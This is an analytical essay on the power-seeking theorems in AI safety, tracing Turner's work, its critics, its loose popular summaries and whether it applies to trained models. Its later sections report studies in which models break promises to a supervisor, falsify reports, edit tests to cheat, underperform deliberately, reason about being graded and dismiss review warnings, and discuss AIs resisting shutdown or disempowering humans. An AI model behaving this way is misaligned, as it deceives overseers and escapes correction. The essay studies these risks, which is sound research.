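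The critic also described a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random. Walking into the ghost leads to one ending for certain, but a player who dodges can't make any particular ending certain, because the ghost's position is part of the state. The proof requires relabelling states so that the certain ending becomes one of the surviving player's possible futures, and no relabelling can turn a certainty into a spread of chances. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this game. Most goals may still favour dodging, since the theorem gives only sufficient conditions. But chance affects almost every real situation, so this is a serious problem for anyone who presents the theorem as a fact about the world.

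Turner and the critic agreed on what the paper should not be cited for, but only the critic thought people still needed to be told. Later citations support the critic's view. OpenAI in 2023 and Bengio's team in 2024 both cited the paper without mentioning the environment.

### What the public has been told

The informal argument was always easier to use with a general audience, because readers can follow its examples without knowing what an orbit is. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Clark points out in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that the field's standard textbook has an example much like Omohundro's, in which a chess machine blackmails its opponent and hijacks extra computing power. The textbook presents this behavior as the logical result of making victory the machine's only objective.

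*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with GPT-4 misleading the TaskRabbit worker. It explains the step from goals to power by noting that someone who wants to drive to another city must first put fuel in the car. It then applies the same reasoning to survival, power and protecting one's goals from change. It cites tests as evidence, including one in which OpenAI's o3 model tried to sabotage attempts to shut it down.

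The guide replaced a 2022 profile. Zershaaneh introduced the new version on the Effective Altruism Forum, describing the old one's case for power-seeking risk as mostly theoretical and the new one as drawing on recent evidence. "Theoretical" need not mean mathematical, so we can infer little from this about how much weight the theorems carried in 2022. But the guide did move towards experiments, as Bengio's team did between 2024 and 2026.

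80,000 Hours hedges the main claims in both profiles. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, a reader's digest of the 2022 article, calls it "possible" that advanced AI will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. In the current profile, 80,000 Hours writes that AIs with long-term goals "may be inclined" to do so. Later in the same profile, it argues that people would try to reprogram or switch off a system with unwanted goals, and concludes that the system's best course "would be to pre-emptively disempower humanity". No theorem about a single agent in an MDP could justify this change from "may" to "would".

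Citing experiments instead of theorems gives readers evidence about real systems, but experiments can also be misdescribed. 80,000 Hours describes an agent, trained on a simple video game, that kept veering off the shortest route to grab a coin. If this refers to CoinRun, the description is backwards, because the CoinRun agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

### How the wording changed

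The researchers themselves began to drop the claim's conditions when they summarized it. In the abstract of the June 2021 version, Turner and colleagues wrote that for most prior beliefs about an agent's reward function, one should expect optimal policies to seek power in the environments they studied. This reads like a forecast. The published abstract is more careful, naming the condition on the environment and limiting the claim to optimal policies: "certain environmental symmetries are sufficient for optimal policies to tend to seek power".

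In the abstract of their 2022 follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli summarised the earlier result as showing that, in fully observable environments, "most reward functions have an optimal policy which seeks power". This summary omits the symmetry condition, without which the claim is false. OpenAI's 2023 sentence also omits the condition and is closer to this abstract than to the theorem, so OpenAI may have trusted the summary.

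Turner and Tadepalli end their abstract by warning that retargetable training procedures "may train real-world agents which seek power over humans". The "may" is appropriate, but the sentence also moves from POWER, a formal measure, to power over humans, which the theorems don't model.

*What are the power-seeking theorems?*, an explainer by Jannes Elstner for the educational site AISafety.info, goes further. Elstner writes that the theorems show that "most reward functions incentivize reinforcement learning agents to take power-seeking actions". This wording also drops "optimal", so the claim appears to cover the systems that engineers actually train. He adds that the agents leave open "as many options as possible", although in the one-way street example most goals favour giving options up. He says the theorems predict more of this behaviour as agents become more advanced, whereas Turner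 and Tadepalli had only speculated that more capable training methods would be easier to retarget.

Elstner does caution that the theorems "do not prove our certain doom", that they rest on many simplifying assumptions, and that people might still build agents aligned with human interests. Few readers will need the first caution, since few will think that a theorem about reward functions makes catastrophe certain, but many could mistakenly conclude that it makes power-seeking likely in any given system.

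After markov (2023) announced the site's latest explainers in *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, a commenter called CarolusRenniusVitellius objected on this point, arguing that the theorems describe a large collection of possible agents, while developers train a particular one. The commenter imagined a game of up to a million steps in which the agent chooses at each step whether to quit. There are a million possible reward functions, one for each step, and each rewards quitting only at that step. At step 436, under 999,564 of these functions, the agent does better by continuing. A developer can still train an agent to quit at step 436, because the developer chooses the reward function.

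Elstner accepted the objection for Turner's papers. In his view, the parameter being changed belongs to the training procedure, not the agent, so those papers weren't about particular trained agents. He thought Krakovna and Kramar's work was an improvement because they did not pick reward functions at random from all possible ones. The commenter agreed that their work bears more directly on individual agents, but still found its model of how agents behave in new situations unrealistic. By the end, Elstner and the commenter agreed that Turner's theorems don't show that a particular agent will probably seek power, though a newcomer could easily conclude from the explainer's central sentence that they do.

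Critics use similar shorthand. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) describes the theorems as attempts to formalise the idea that artificial agents are "likely to be power-seeking". That fairly describes what some of their authors hoped for, especially given the bolder sentences in Turner's dissertation, but the proofs only count goals.

Clark's August 2026 preprint contains both a loose summary and some of the most careful wording in this literature. Clark writes that power-seeking "is not a hypothesis about future superintelligences" because it is "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible". He lists three settings: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, and small simulated grid worlds. He says he claims no more than this, and that whether today's frontier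 systems internally represent shutdown as a cost is an open empirical question.

The caveat is accurate, but it undercuts the opening contrast, because the claim about superintelligence remains a hypothesis after a proof about grids and ideal policies. The list also misplaces the symmetry. Turner and colleagues needed symmetry in the environment, and the counterexample in Turner's dissertation shows that a symmetric reward distribution is not enough. The word "measured" could also mislead, since POWERplay, the software Clark cites for the grid worlds, measures the strength of incentives in a simulation, not whether a deployed system seeks power.

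Elsewhere Clark is more precise than most writers who cite the theorems. He reminds readers to "note the quantifier", because the 2021 result concerns most, not all, reward functions under symmetry assumptions. He describes the 2022 results as tendencies across a space of goals, "not facts about any fixed agent". He also notes that the 2023 paper is analytic, not experimental.

He can be this precise because his main argument doesn't depend on the count. Suppose an agent's project would be worth 100 units if nobody interfered and 50 if people stopped it. With a 10% chance of intervention, the project's expected value is 95. With a 20% chance, it is 90. Other things being equal, the agent gains from anything that makes people less likely to step in. The reasoning applies to one goal at a time, so it doesn't matter how many other goals would favour the same action. It does require that the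 goal takes time to achieve, that its success doesn't depend on human welfare, and that the agent sees no chance that the people who stop it are correcting a mistake. An agent unsure of its own objective could reasonably prefer to let people intervene.

Clark uses the theorems only as supporting evidence that such incentives are typical. He concedes that even in his own argument, a "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction." In other words, knowing that an agent would gain something from avoiding human control doesn't tell us whether the gain would be large enough to affect its behavior.

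## What does the theorems' first author now say about them?

Alexander Turner now thinks that his best-known theorem is of almost no use for predicting what trained AI systems will do. He came to this view in 2022 and has repeated it since, in stronger and weaker forms. He has never said that the proofs are wrong, and he does not say that AI is safe, though someone who hears only that he has "disowned" his theorems could easily assume either. He works on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

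### The exchange with Richard Ngo

When Turner's first theorems were new and his results covered only optimal policies, Richard Ngo raised the objection that later persuaded Turner. Ngo is an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. In a forum thread, Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo replied that this depends on how the agent develops. He argued that a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet would probably come to want power if it were trained on a random reward function, but a neural network that starts with random weights would probably get stuck on a mediocre strategy and never form the concept of a goal.

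Turner accepted this but rejected Ngo's next claim, that thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided. Ngo argued that the best possible design for human reproductive success would probably have babies born knowing an enormous amount, which doesn't help predict what people do. He also said he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, yet could say confidently that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

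Turner defended studying optimal policies as a simplified problem to solve first, just as physicists may begin with a spherical cow and then ask which differences from real cows matter. He also argued that researchers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on the optimal policy. This second argument was weak because the proofs cover only simple methods that keep a separate entry for every state, which nobody uses for serious tasks. He partly admitted this weakness in a footnote.

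Ngo accepted simplification in general but objected that an optimal policy models a different phenomenon from intelligence. In his version of the spherical-cow joke, Turner could model the cow as a sphere only by making it infinitely heavy, so the cow that seemed to roll downhill was really swallowing the hill. For a small MDP, the optimal policy is a table listing the right move for each state. Ngo called this "a cheat sheet" that resembles skill only in very simple cases. The table leaves out how a system learns and what it fails to discover, which largely determine what a real system does.

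Turner's best reply didn't assume that the agent acts optimally. He couldn't say how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he could predict that Kasparov wouldn't let him force checkmate in two moves. Likewise, if we can see that avoiding shutdown helps an agent achieve most goals, a much more intelligent agent can see it too. This is a good argument about an agent that has a goal and pursues it competently, but Ngo doubted that training would reliably produce one. The goals a network might learn could be very different from the set of all reward functions. Perhaps networks learn rules of conduct easily but struggle to learn to plan for outcomes, in which case almost any reward function could produce an agent that does well without seeking power. Turner agreed that this mattered, but remained "highly skeptical" that his idealised theory made anyone reason worse.

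He later added a note to the thread saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies, that he himself had been "very wrong to disagree", and that the error had made his work "way less impactful".

### What Turner hoped for in 2021

In September 2021, Turner said on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, that the first paper by itself shouldn't be "a significant update for real world AI risk", because it assumes optimal policies and full observability. So he was already cautious about the paper before he changed his mind about the approach.

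Filan raised an awkward case for the theory, in which every game of Pac-Man ends on the same "game over" screen. An agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time then has no particular reason to stay alive, because the endless time on that screen outweighs everything before it. Filan said such far-sighted agents seemed a bad model of what smart agents would do. Turner agreed and suggested looking instead at agents that discount the future slightly.

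Turner also explained how much the result depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal can assign any value to any complete history of actions and observations, then, at least in a deterministic environment, as many goals favour going left as going right at every fork, and the tendency to seek power disappears. The tendency returns strongly if goals can depend only on what the agent observes.

Goodhart's law holds, roughly, that optimising a stand-in for what you want gets you less of what you want. Turner thought this could explain why a machine with a slightly wrong goal would do somewhat badly, but not why everyone would die. He had hopes for the wider theory because he saw power-seeking as a large part of the missing explanation. He guessed that only a "vanishingly small number" of real-world objectives would turn out well if a system competently maximised them, but none of his theorems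 showed this.

Near the end of the interview, Turner gave the best argument he could for sceptics such as Yann LeCun. The argument was that AI systems might learn a strong drive to cooperate, along with fairly narrow goals that work like a sophisticated thermostat. He didn't find this "super convincing". Yet within a year he was defending a theory in which narrow goals tied to particular situations were central.

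### The change of mind in 2022

That theory was shard theory, which Turner developed with another researcher, Quintin Pope, after the two noticed in early 2022 what Turner calls "glaring problems" in the classic arguments for AI risk. According to shard theory, both people and trained systems are best understood as having many goals that different situations activate. For example, most people care more about a friend they can see than about one they can't, which is hard to explain if they are pursuing one fixed objective. Turner already had doubts when he finished his dissertation, with its confident sentence about AI resisting correction, around the middle of that year.

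In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner wrote that he was proud of what he had accomplished, but began with his mistakes. Victoria Krakovna asked in the comments why he wished he had stopped working on power-seeking sooner. He answered that such research was "more useful than nothing", but that he couldn't imagine anyone later concluding that the field might have failed to solve alignment without it. Krakovna could imagine this, because she thought researchers might use his formal theory to design systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within safe limits.

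Turner was judging the work by whether it would help solve alignment. A proof that doesn't help solve the problem could still be good evidence that the problem exists, so we learn more from his comment about his priorities than about the theorems' bearing on risk.

In the entry for 25 July 2022 on his public list of mistakes, Turner writes that he spent "thousands of hours" proving theorems about reinforcement-learning agents before he realised that reward is not the optimization target. In other words, a system trained with rewards need not end up pursuing reward. He writes that this realisation "opened up a crack in my alignment worldview".

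NeurIPS accepted the second paper that year. In his announcement, Turner wrote that whenever he imagined posting it, he felt that sharing the result would "just make it worse", because he now thought the usual worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided. He judged that the 2021 paper made the mistake about reward "super strongly" and that the new one made it less badly.

Even so, Turner recommended the new paper for explaining power-seeking to machine-learning researchers. It does not require optimality, full observability or a finite number of options, and it covers agents that settle for a good-enough outcome. He wrote that, unlike its predecessor, it "actually has a shot" of applying to realistic agents and training processes.

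### Harsher words in 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023, Turner added a warning to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, the post with the candy game. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He wrote that it gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do, and that he expected it to damage the intuitions of any researcher who had not first understood his argument about reward.

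Turner wrote "practically irrelevant" in a note on the post explaining an early version of the 2021 paper. In the same note, he credits the 2022 paper with moving away from optimal policies and treating reward functions more realistically, so quoting the phrase as his verdict on all the power-seeking theorems goes too far.

Turner was less careful to separate the two papers in 2024. In an essay that began as a memo for a retreat, he criticised counting arguments for the claim that AI systems will scheme against people. He wrote that the idea of AI as a reward maximiser had led him to misdirect "thousands of hours" into proving power-seeking theorems. In a footnote, he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and listed both papers. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the 2022 paper might apply to real systems. A joke in a polemical essay deserves less weight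 than a considered recommendation, but Turner has not defended the 2022 paper consistently.

Also in 2024, he withdrew his endorsement of a 2021 post that used the game Minesweeper to explain orbits. He had concluded in the post that the theory was beginning to explain why alignment is "so hard by default". He still considers the technical explanations correct, but writes in his 2024 note that the post's "speculation seems wrong".

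One proof in that post established much less than Turner speculated. Turner asked whether designers could stay safe by choosing simple reward functions. He pointed out that a little extra code, which swaps rewards between states, turns any reward function that doesn't favour power-seeking into one that does. If each additional bit of code halves a function's probability and the swap takes c bits, power-seeking functions together have at least 1/2^c times the probability of the others. For a ten-bit swap, that minimum is about a thousandth. Turner acknowledged that the bound looked weak and argued that the real share might well be large, which the theorem allows but doesn't establish.

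In his most balanced assessment, from October 2024, Turner said he felt "conflicted" about the papers. He was happy and proud of his thesis and the 281 theorems he had proved, but thought the papers showed a "brash, loud confusion" typical of LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, around 2018. He admitted that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies help to forecast whether reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking. He was worried that readers would misapply a true result, whereas papers are usually retracted for false results or bad data. He had already added disclaimers about reward to the paper.

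### What he has not withdrawn

In the note conceding Ngo's point, Turner added that the theorems do have interesting implications, though for "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". That is, if a trained system represents possible outcomes in its own terms, ranks them, and plans to bring about those it ranks highly, we could apply the theorems to its own ranking instead of to the reward used to train it. In the candy game, four of the six possible rankings would still favour waiting. To predict what the system will do, we would also need to know whether training produces planners of this kind and which rankings it tends to give them.

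He also continues to worry about AI, though less than he once did. In September 2024, he wrote that he no longer felt so gloomy about the technical problem of alignment, and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse. The essay from that year lists his concerns:

- people who build autonomous agents out of AI models and set them to work on large-scale projects
- competitive pressure to hand economic decisions over to machines
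- misuse of AI by states
- wealth and power collecting in opaque automated systems and in the hands of their owners

Turner wrote in the same essay that he was not arguing that alignment is easy. He disputed the claim that larger models with light additional training would start scheming even if nobody trained them to pursue goals. He explicitly excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous. Much of what people now worry about involves such systems, so his essay gives little reassurance about them. He also supported testing for power-seeking and taking "decisive and specific countermeasures" if a system sought power on its own initiative.

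### His position in 2025 and 2026

Turner returned to the subject around the start of 2026 in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, an essay answering Zack Davis, who had said that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and has nothing to do with AI psychology. Rob Bensinger had made a similar case in 2023. He argued that if we picked a plan at random, with shorter plans likelier, and knew only that it would achieve something superhumanly ambitious, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

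Turner first argues that "most" refers to goals in instrumental convergence, but to successful plans in Bensinger's argument. He calls Bensinger's idea "success-conditioned convergence" and argues that both ideas need assumptions about how an AI chooses what to do, which is all he means by "psychology". For example, the most promising plan might have a 90% chance of success but be dangerous, while the best safe plan has a 70% chance. The 20-point gap is a fact about the world, but whether an AI accepts the lower chance for the sake of safety depends on how it makes choices.

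One commenter replied with an example from physics. Two gas containers are joined by an open sliding door. If you close the door, you will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements are that lopsided. You could in principle track every particle and move the door to let them through in one direction only, but the rarity of lopsided arrangements still explains why you will fail. The commenter suggested that the density of dangerous plans might explain AI risk in the same way. Turner partly disagreed, insisting that one can't blame the space of programs and ignore how people generate programs from it.

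The commenter was right that Turner's argument alone doesn't settle how dangerous real systems' plans will be. But in the gas example, physics gives good reason to treat the arrangements as about equally likely, and Bensinger would need a comparable reason for AI plans. Turner doesn't rule one out. He thinks it a reasonable conjecture that training hard for success might by default produce systems that choose dangerous plans, and he says he isn't arguing that building transformative AI is safe.

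He also still uses his own mathematics in the essay. He cites the 2022 paper, whose theorems hold for some decision procedures and fail for others, to show that instrumental convergence depends on how an AI makes decisions. This is a change from his earlier use of the theorems to argue that power-seeking is the normal case.

In forum comments from about the same period, Turner wrote that counting arguments are invalid unless they take into account what neural networks tend to learn. He urged people to drop the old analogies and "gather evidence to learn how it actually works". He still reasons about misaligned planners, however. In one comment, he imagined an AI with bad goals that knows people can build perfectly realistic tests. It would behave well in any situation that might be a test and misbehave only where it thought people couldn't stage one, so making tests realistic would never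 be enough to catch it. In keeping with his concern about misuse by states, he has also backed Anthropic in a legal dispute with the US government, saying that existing laws were not designed to protect people against AI analysis of surveillance data.

### How much his verdict should count

Turner is about as reliable a source as there is on what the theorems assume and whether the proofs hold. On how neural networks form goals, he is one informed researcher among many, so his change of mind should persuade us only as far as his reasons do. Turner first rejected Ngo's objections and later accepted them, but their strength did not change. A reader who deferred to him both in 2021 and now would have held two opposite views without examining either argument.

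Turner's record since 2022 is another reason to look at the arguments themselves. In January 2025, he added an entry to his list of mistakes about steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. He had expected them to make models more truthful in general, but on an updated version of Google's Gemini they did no better than well-chosen prompts. Turner counted this as slight evidence against shard theory, the view that had replaced his older picture of AI goals. To his credit, he published the result. It doesn't show that the older picture was right, but it shows that his present views are open to revision too.

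Turner also speaks only for himself, and we can't infer from his regret whether his 2021 co-authors, Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch and Prasad Tadepalli, share it.

His two main reasons are that optimal policies are a poor guide to trained systems and that training doesn't simply install reward as a goal. These are strong objections to forecasting from the 2021 theorem, but they are weaker against his old argument about Kasparov, which requires only a capable agent that has its own goals and can recognize what would thwart them.

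## Do the results carry over to trained AI systems?

Turner doubts that his 2021 theorem can predict what trained systems will do, largely because of his view of how reward works in training. The theorem treats a reward function as a goal and describes what a perfect pursuer of that goal would do. In training, developers use a reward function to score what a system has just done, then adjust the system according to the score. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that the system will probably not come to pursue the score itself. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a cleaning robot of this kind would rather have its reward button pressed than put trash away.

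### What a reward does to a system

Turner's essay concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, without learning a model of the world to plan with. They include REINFORCE and its descendant PPO. The basic update is short enough to run by hand. Suppose a robot that finds trash either bins it or leaves it, and a single number θ fixes the probability p that it bins the trash:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

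The robot acts and receives a reward R, and training then changes θ:

change in θ = α × R × g

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and g is the slope of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. This slope is 1 − p if the robot binned the trash and −p if it left the trash alone. In this example, θ starts at 0, so p is 50%, α is 1, and the robot bins the trash once.

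| Reward for binning | Change in θ | New probability of binning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 1 | +0.5 | 62% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | −0.5 | 38% |

Reward only scales the change to the parameters θ, so a reward of 2 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with twice the learning rate.

If the robot bins trash three times and gets a reward of 1 each time, θ rises to 1.17 and p, the probability that it bins trash, rises to 76%. If the reward is then disconnected, the robot still bins trash 76% of the time. Rewarding it for leaving trash on the floor wouldn't change its behavior until further updates changed θ. The robot has no internal representation of reward, so it can't be pursuing reward.

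Averaged over both actions, the update equals α × p(1 − p) × (reward for binning − reward for leaving), which always points towards higher expected reward. It is fair to say that the training procedure optimises for reward, but it is a mistake to assume that the system it trains does too. The example shows only that reward need not become a goal, because a robot with one adjustable number can represent very little. A large network could represent reward, and Turner needed further arguments to show that reward probably wouldn't be a major goal for it.

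Turner starts from what the network is computing when the reward arrives. A robot that is putting trash away is presumably processing trash, bins and arm movements, so the update strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. Thoughts about reward would also grow stronger if they had helped to produce the action, and Turner accepts that this is one way to get a reward optimizer. But he sees no reason to expect such thoughts early on. He argues that one might as well expect a robot that works in a blue room to put trash away for the sake of blue walls.

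One reply is that training selects for agents that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for reproductive fitness but produced people who mostly pursue other things. Selecting for reward also selects for any trait that goes along with earning it. For example, if the rewarded goal is the only red object in the training environment, agents that seek red objects earn just as much reward as agents that seek the goal itself.

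Some reinforcement-learning methods do provably find the policy that earns the most reward. But the proofs assume that the agent tries everything, and Turner points out that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. If the cleaning robot had a third option, a button that gives a reward of 100, and a one-in-a-million chance of pressing it on each occasion, there would be only about a 1% chance that it pressed the button at all in 10,000 occasions. Until it did, the reward of 100 would have no effect on training, but a single press would make pressing almost certain from then on. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it understands what the button does.

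By that stage, he argues, the robot would leave the button alone, because it would foresee that pressing the button would make it stop caring about trash. This is an instrumental-convergence argument, since protecting one's current goals is useful for achieving most goals. In a footnote, Quintin Pope adds that the AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values. The essay therefore does little to ease worries about power-seeking. It disputes one account of where an AI's goals come from, but both men still reason about what an AI with other goals would find useful.

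Turner also revised the essay after publication. He had originally written that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, but in November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general. He replaced it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The new claim is less likely to be wrong, but it reveals less about what the network is "thinking", which his forecast depends on.

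### Why the theorem's count does not transfer

In the candy game, waiting is optimal for four of the six arrangements of rewards. Suppose we train an agent on that game, and it starts with such a strong lean towards candy that it never tries waiting. If candy is the best reward, we can make waiting optimal by raising the reward for chocolate or the hug above candy's. But the agent never receives the higher reward, so the change doesn't affect its training, and it still learns to choose candy. The count of four in six is still correct for optimal behavior, but we can't use it to predict how often trained agents will wait.

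Better exploration would fix this particular failure, but it would not show what the agent does elsewhere. An agent that has learned to wait and then take chocolate may have learned to like chocolate, to go right at forks, or to keep its options open, and these habits lead to different behavior in a new environment that contains an off switch. The 2021 theorem extends from the old environment to the new one by assuming that the same reward function governs the agent in both. If reward only shaped the agent during training, nothing supports that assumption, and proving that an action is optimal for most reward functions does not show that the agent will take it.

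### Cases in which reward does become the target

Some systems do search for high reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to judge the positions it reaches. Its score depends only on winning, and programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory while ahead to make the win safer. It is natural to say that the program pursues the win rather than the network's learned estimates, because the longer it searches, the more its choice depends on how games actually end and the less on those estimates.

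Turner added a note in September 2023 limiting the essay to methods without such a model, though in the text he had guessed that its main lessons apply more widely. The 2021 theorem is a reasonable first approximation for a planner with an accurate model of its world and its reward. But a planner that has to learn its reward from experience must guess what unfamiliar outcomes are worth, and the theorem doesn't cover how it makes those guesses.

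Language models may be different, because they read about reinforcement learning before they undergo any and can reason in words about how their work will be graded. Working out what the grader wants helps in every environment. This weakens Turner's comparison with blue walls, which accompany reward in only one room. Turner partly conceded this in 2022. He allowed that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward more consistently than the skills for any single task, and said that he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. He also expected capable agents to care about reward to some extent, as a secondary value.

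Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and needs no roundabout reasoning, though the same is true of several similar goals. A comment on *Physics of RL: Toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* adds that an AI that reasons about reward may also discover good strategies faster, so training could favour such reasoning even if it is ineffective at first. But Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, point out that an AI that pursues reward, an AI with a bundle of context-dependent habits and an AI with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all behave in ways that training favours. Good performance in training therefore can't show which of these motivations an AI has.

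### Do language models pursue reward?

To test whether the results carry over to trained systems, researchers have changed what a model believes about its reward. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents about what reward models (the automated judges that score answers in training) prefer. The model began to act on those preferences, even in cases it had not been taught. So a language model can learn a fact about its reward and act on it. Because the researchers planted the objective, the study doesn't show whether ordinary training produces one.

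Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, put that question to OpenAI's o3. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. The other copy reads the reverse. The documents describe only what each party likes and never show an AI acting on it. The researchers then set both copies ordinary programming tasks and measure

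(rate of single quotes when the grader likes them) − (rate when the users like them)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. The conflict is necessary because, in early trials, a model that learned only one party's taste tended to attribute it to everyone else.

To test the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known party (the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership) and checked whether the gaps pointed to the right party. They mostly did. With the grader-pleasing model, swapping the grader's and users' tastes changed how often it made one stylistic choice by 81 percentage points. But the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to how they trained that model, partly because the model they started from already favoured the grader.

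They then tested four snapshots of o3 taken during reinforcement learning aimed purely at capabilities, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law grew in each case between the earliest and latest snapshots. The gaps between those other parties changed much less. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the rise in the gap favouring the grader was small and uncertain.

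A further experiment tested honesty instead of punctuation. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then found that it could finish the task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Snapshot of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty |
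|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. After reading that honesty would be rewarded, it mostly stopped lying, even though the same documents said that its developers preferred finishing. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

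Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests that graded them. On one stylistic choice, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another openly available model. The documents never mentioned that kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

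This is good evidence against the confident version of Turner's forecast. It does not undermine his logical point, and in one way supports it. If reward became the goal by definition, the early snapshot would have been as sensitive to the grader as the late one. However, the evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in ways that nobody checked.

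OpenAI had published related findings in March 2026, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario given to the model. They read o3's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Over the same stretch of training, the share of alignment tests in which o3's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tasks. Broader metagaming also rose on ordinary engineering problems, and in at least one test it rose while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

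Safety training affected metagaming unevenly. In the report-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test of whether the model would deliberately underperform, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%. Where both fell, Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had learned not to write down the worse ones. Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use, appearing in roughly 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

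A model can reason about a grader without trying to satisfy it. In a test where the model could misreport its survey answers to a safety board, it talked about oversight more as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended about where it began. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes: a tirade* questions whether the published transcripts show metagaming at all. Gaming a task also doesn't prove that a model is thinking about its score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found only a weak tendency for models to exploit loopholes more when they reasoned harder, and the size of the effect varied considerably between models. The belief experiments avoid most of these problems because they measure the model's behaviour and don't rely on interpreting its reasoning. There is also some evidence from model internals. Højmark and colleagues report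 Anthropic's finding that suppressing the representation of a grader inside Claude Fable 5, a model from 2026, changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

Why a model wants a high score matters a good deal for the power-seeking theorems. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a test in which the instructions ask for one kind of number but a visible hint suggests that the grader rewards another. The late o3 snapshot followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It sometimes did so even after a warning that people would review its reasoning, dismissing the warning as a bluff. One commenter thought that only a model that cared about its score on the present task would cheat so openly, since a schemer with long-term plans would avoid giving itself away. The test's author replied that we can't tell, since a model with long-term aims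 might also have picked up the habit of chasing scores because it works.

A model that pursues only its present score gives little weight to the distant future. In the theorems' terms, its discount rate γ is low or its horizon ends with the task, while the results on shutdown require a high γ and a longer horizon. Such a model would have a reason to avoid being switched off before it was graded, and none that we know of afterwards. It could still do harm, for instance by tampering with the grading. But finding that models pursue reward doesn't restore the 2021 theorem's conclusion unless they also pursue it over the long run.

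### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli tried to avoid these problems by assuming less about the agent. They treat training as a process that takes in a reward function and produces a policy, and ask whether rearranging the reward function changes the kind of policy produced. Their proof links retargetability in the training process to power-seeking in the resulting policies, without requiring those policies to be optimal or to have reward as their goal.

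The theorem requires n rearrangements that each redirect the agent from one outcome to the other. The same n rearrangements must do this throughout an orbit, and every rearranged setting must be among those under consideration.

The theorem applies to a surprisingly varied set of decision procedures, including agents that maximise expected utility, agents that choose an outcome at random, and a simple learner that tries the five opening moves in Montezuma's Revenge, estimates the value of each and then sticks with the best. Turner and Tadepalli even include a dial numbered 1 to 6, which makes Pac-Man die at 1 and survive at every other number. The theorem is general enough to cover a dial that has no goals and whose numbers are arbitrary. The example also shows why we can't infer a probability from the theorem. Pac-Man survives at five of the six settings, but whoever sets the dial may always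 choose 1.

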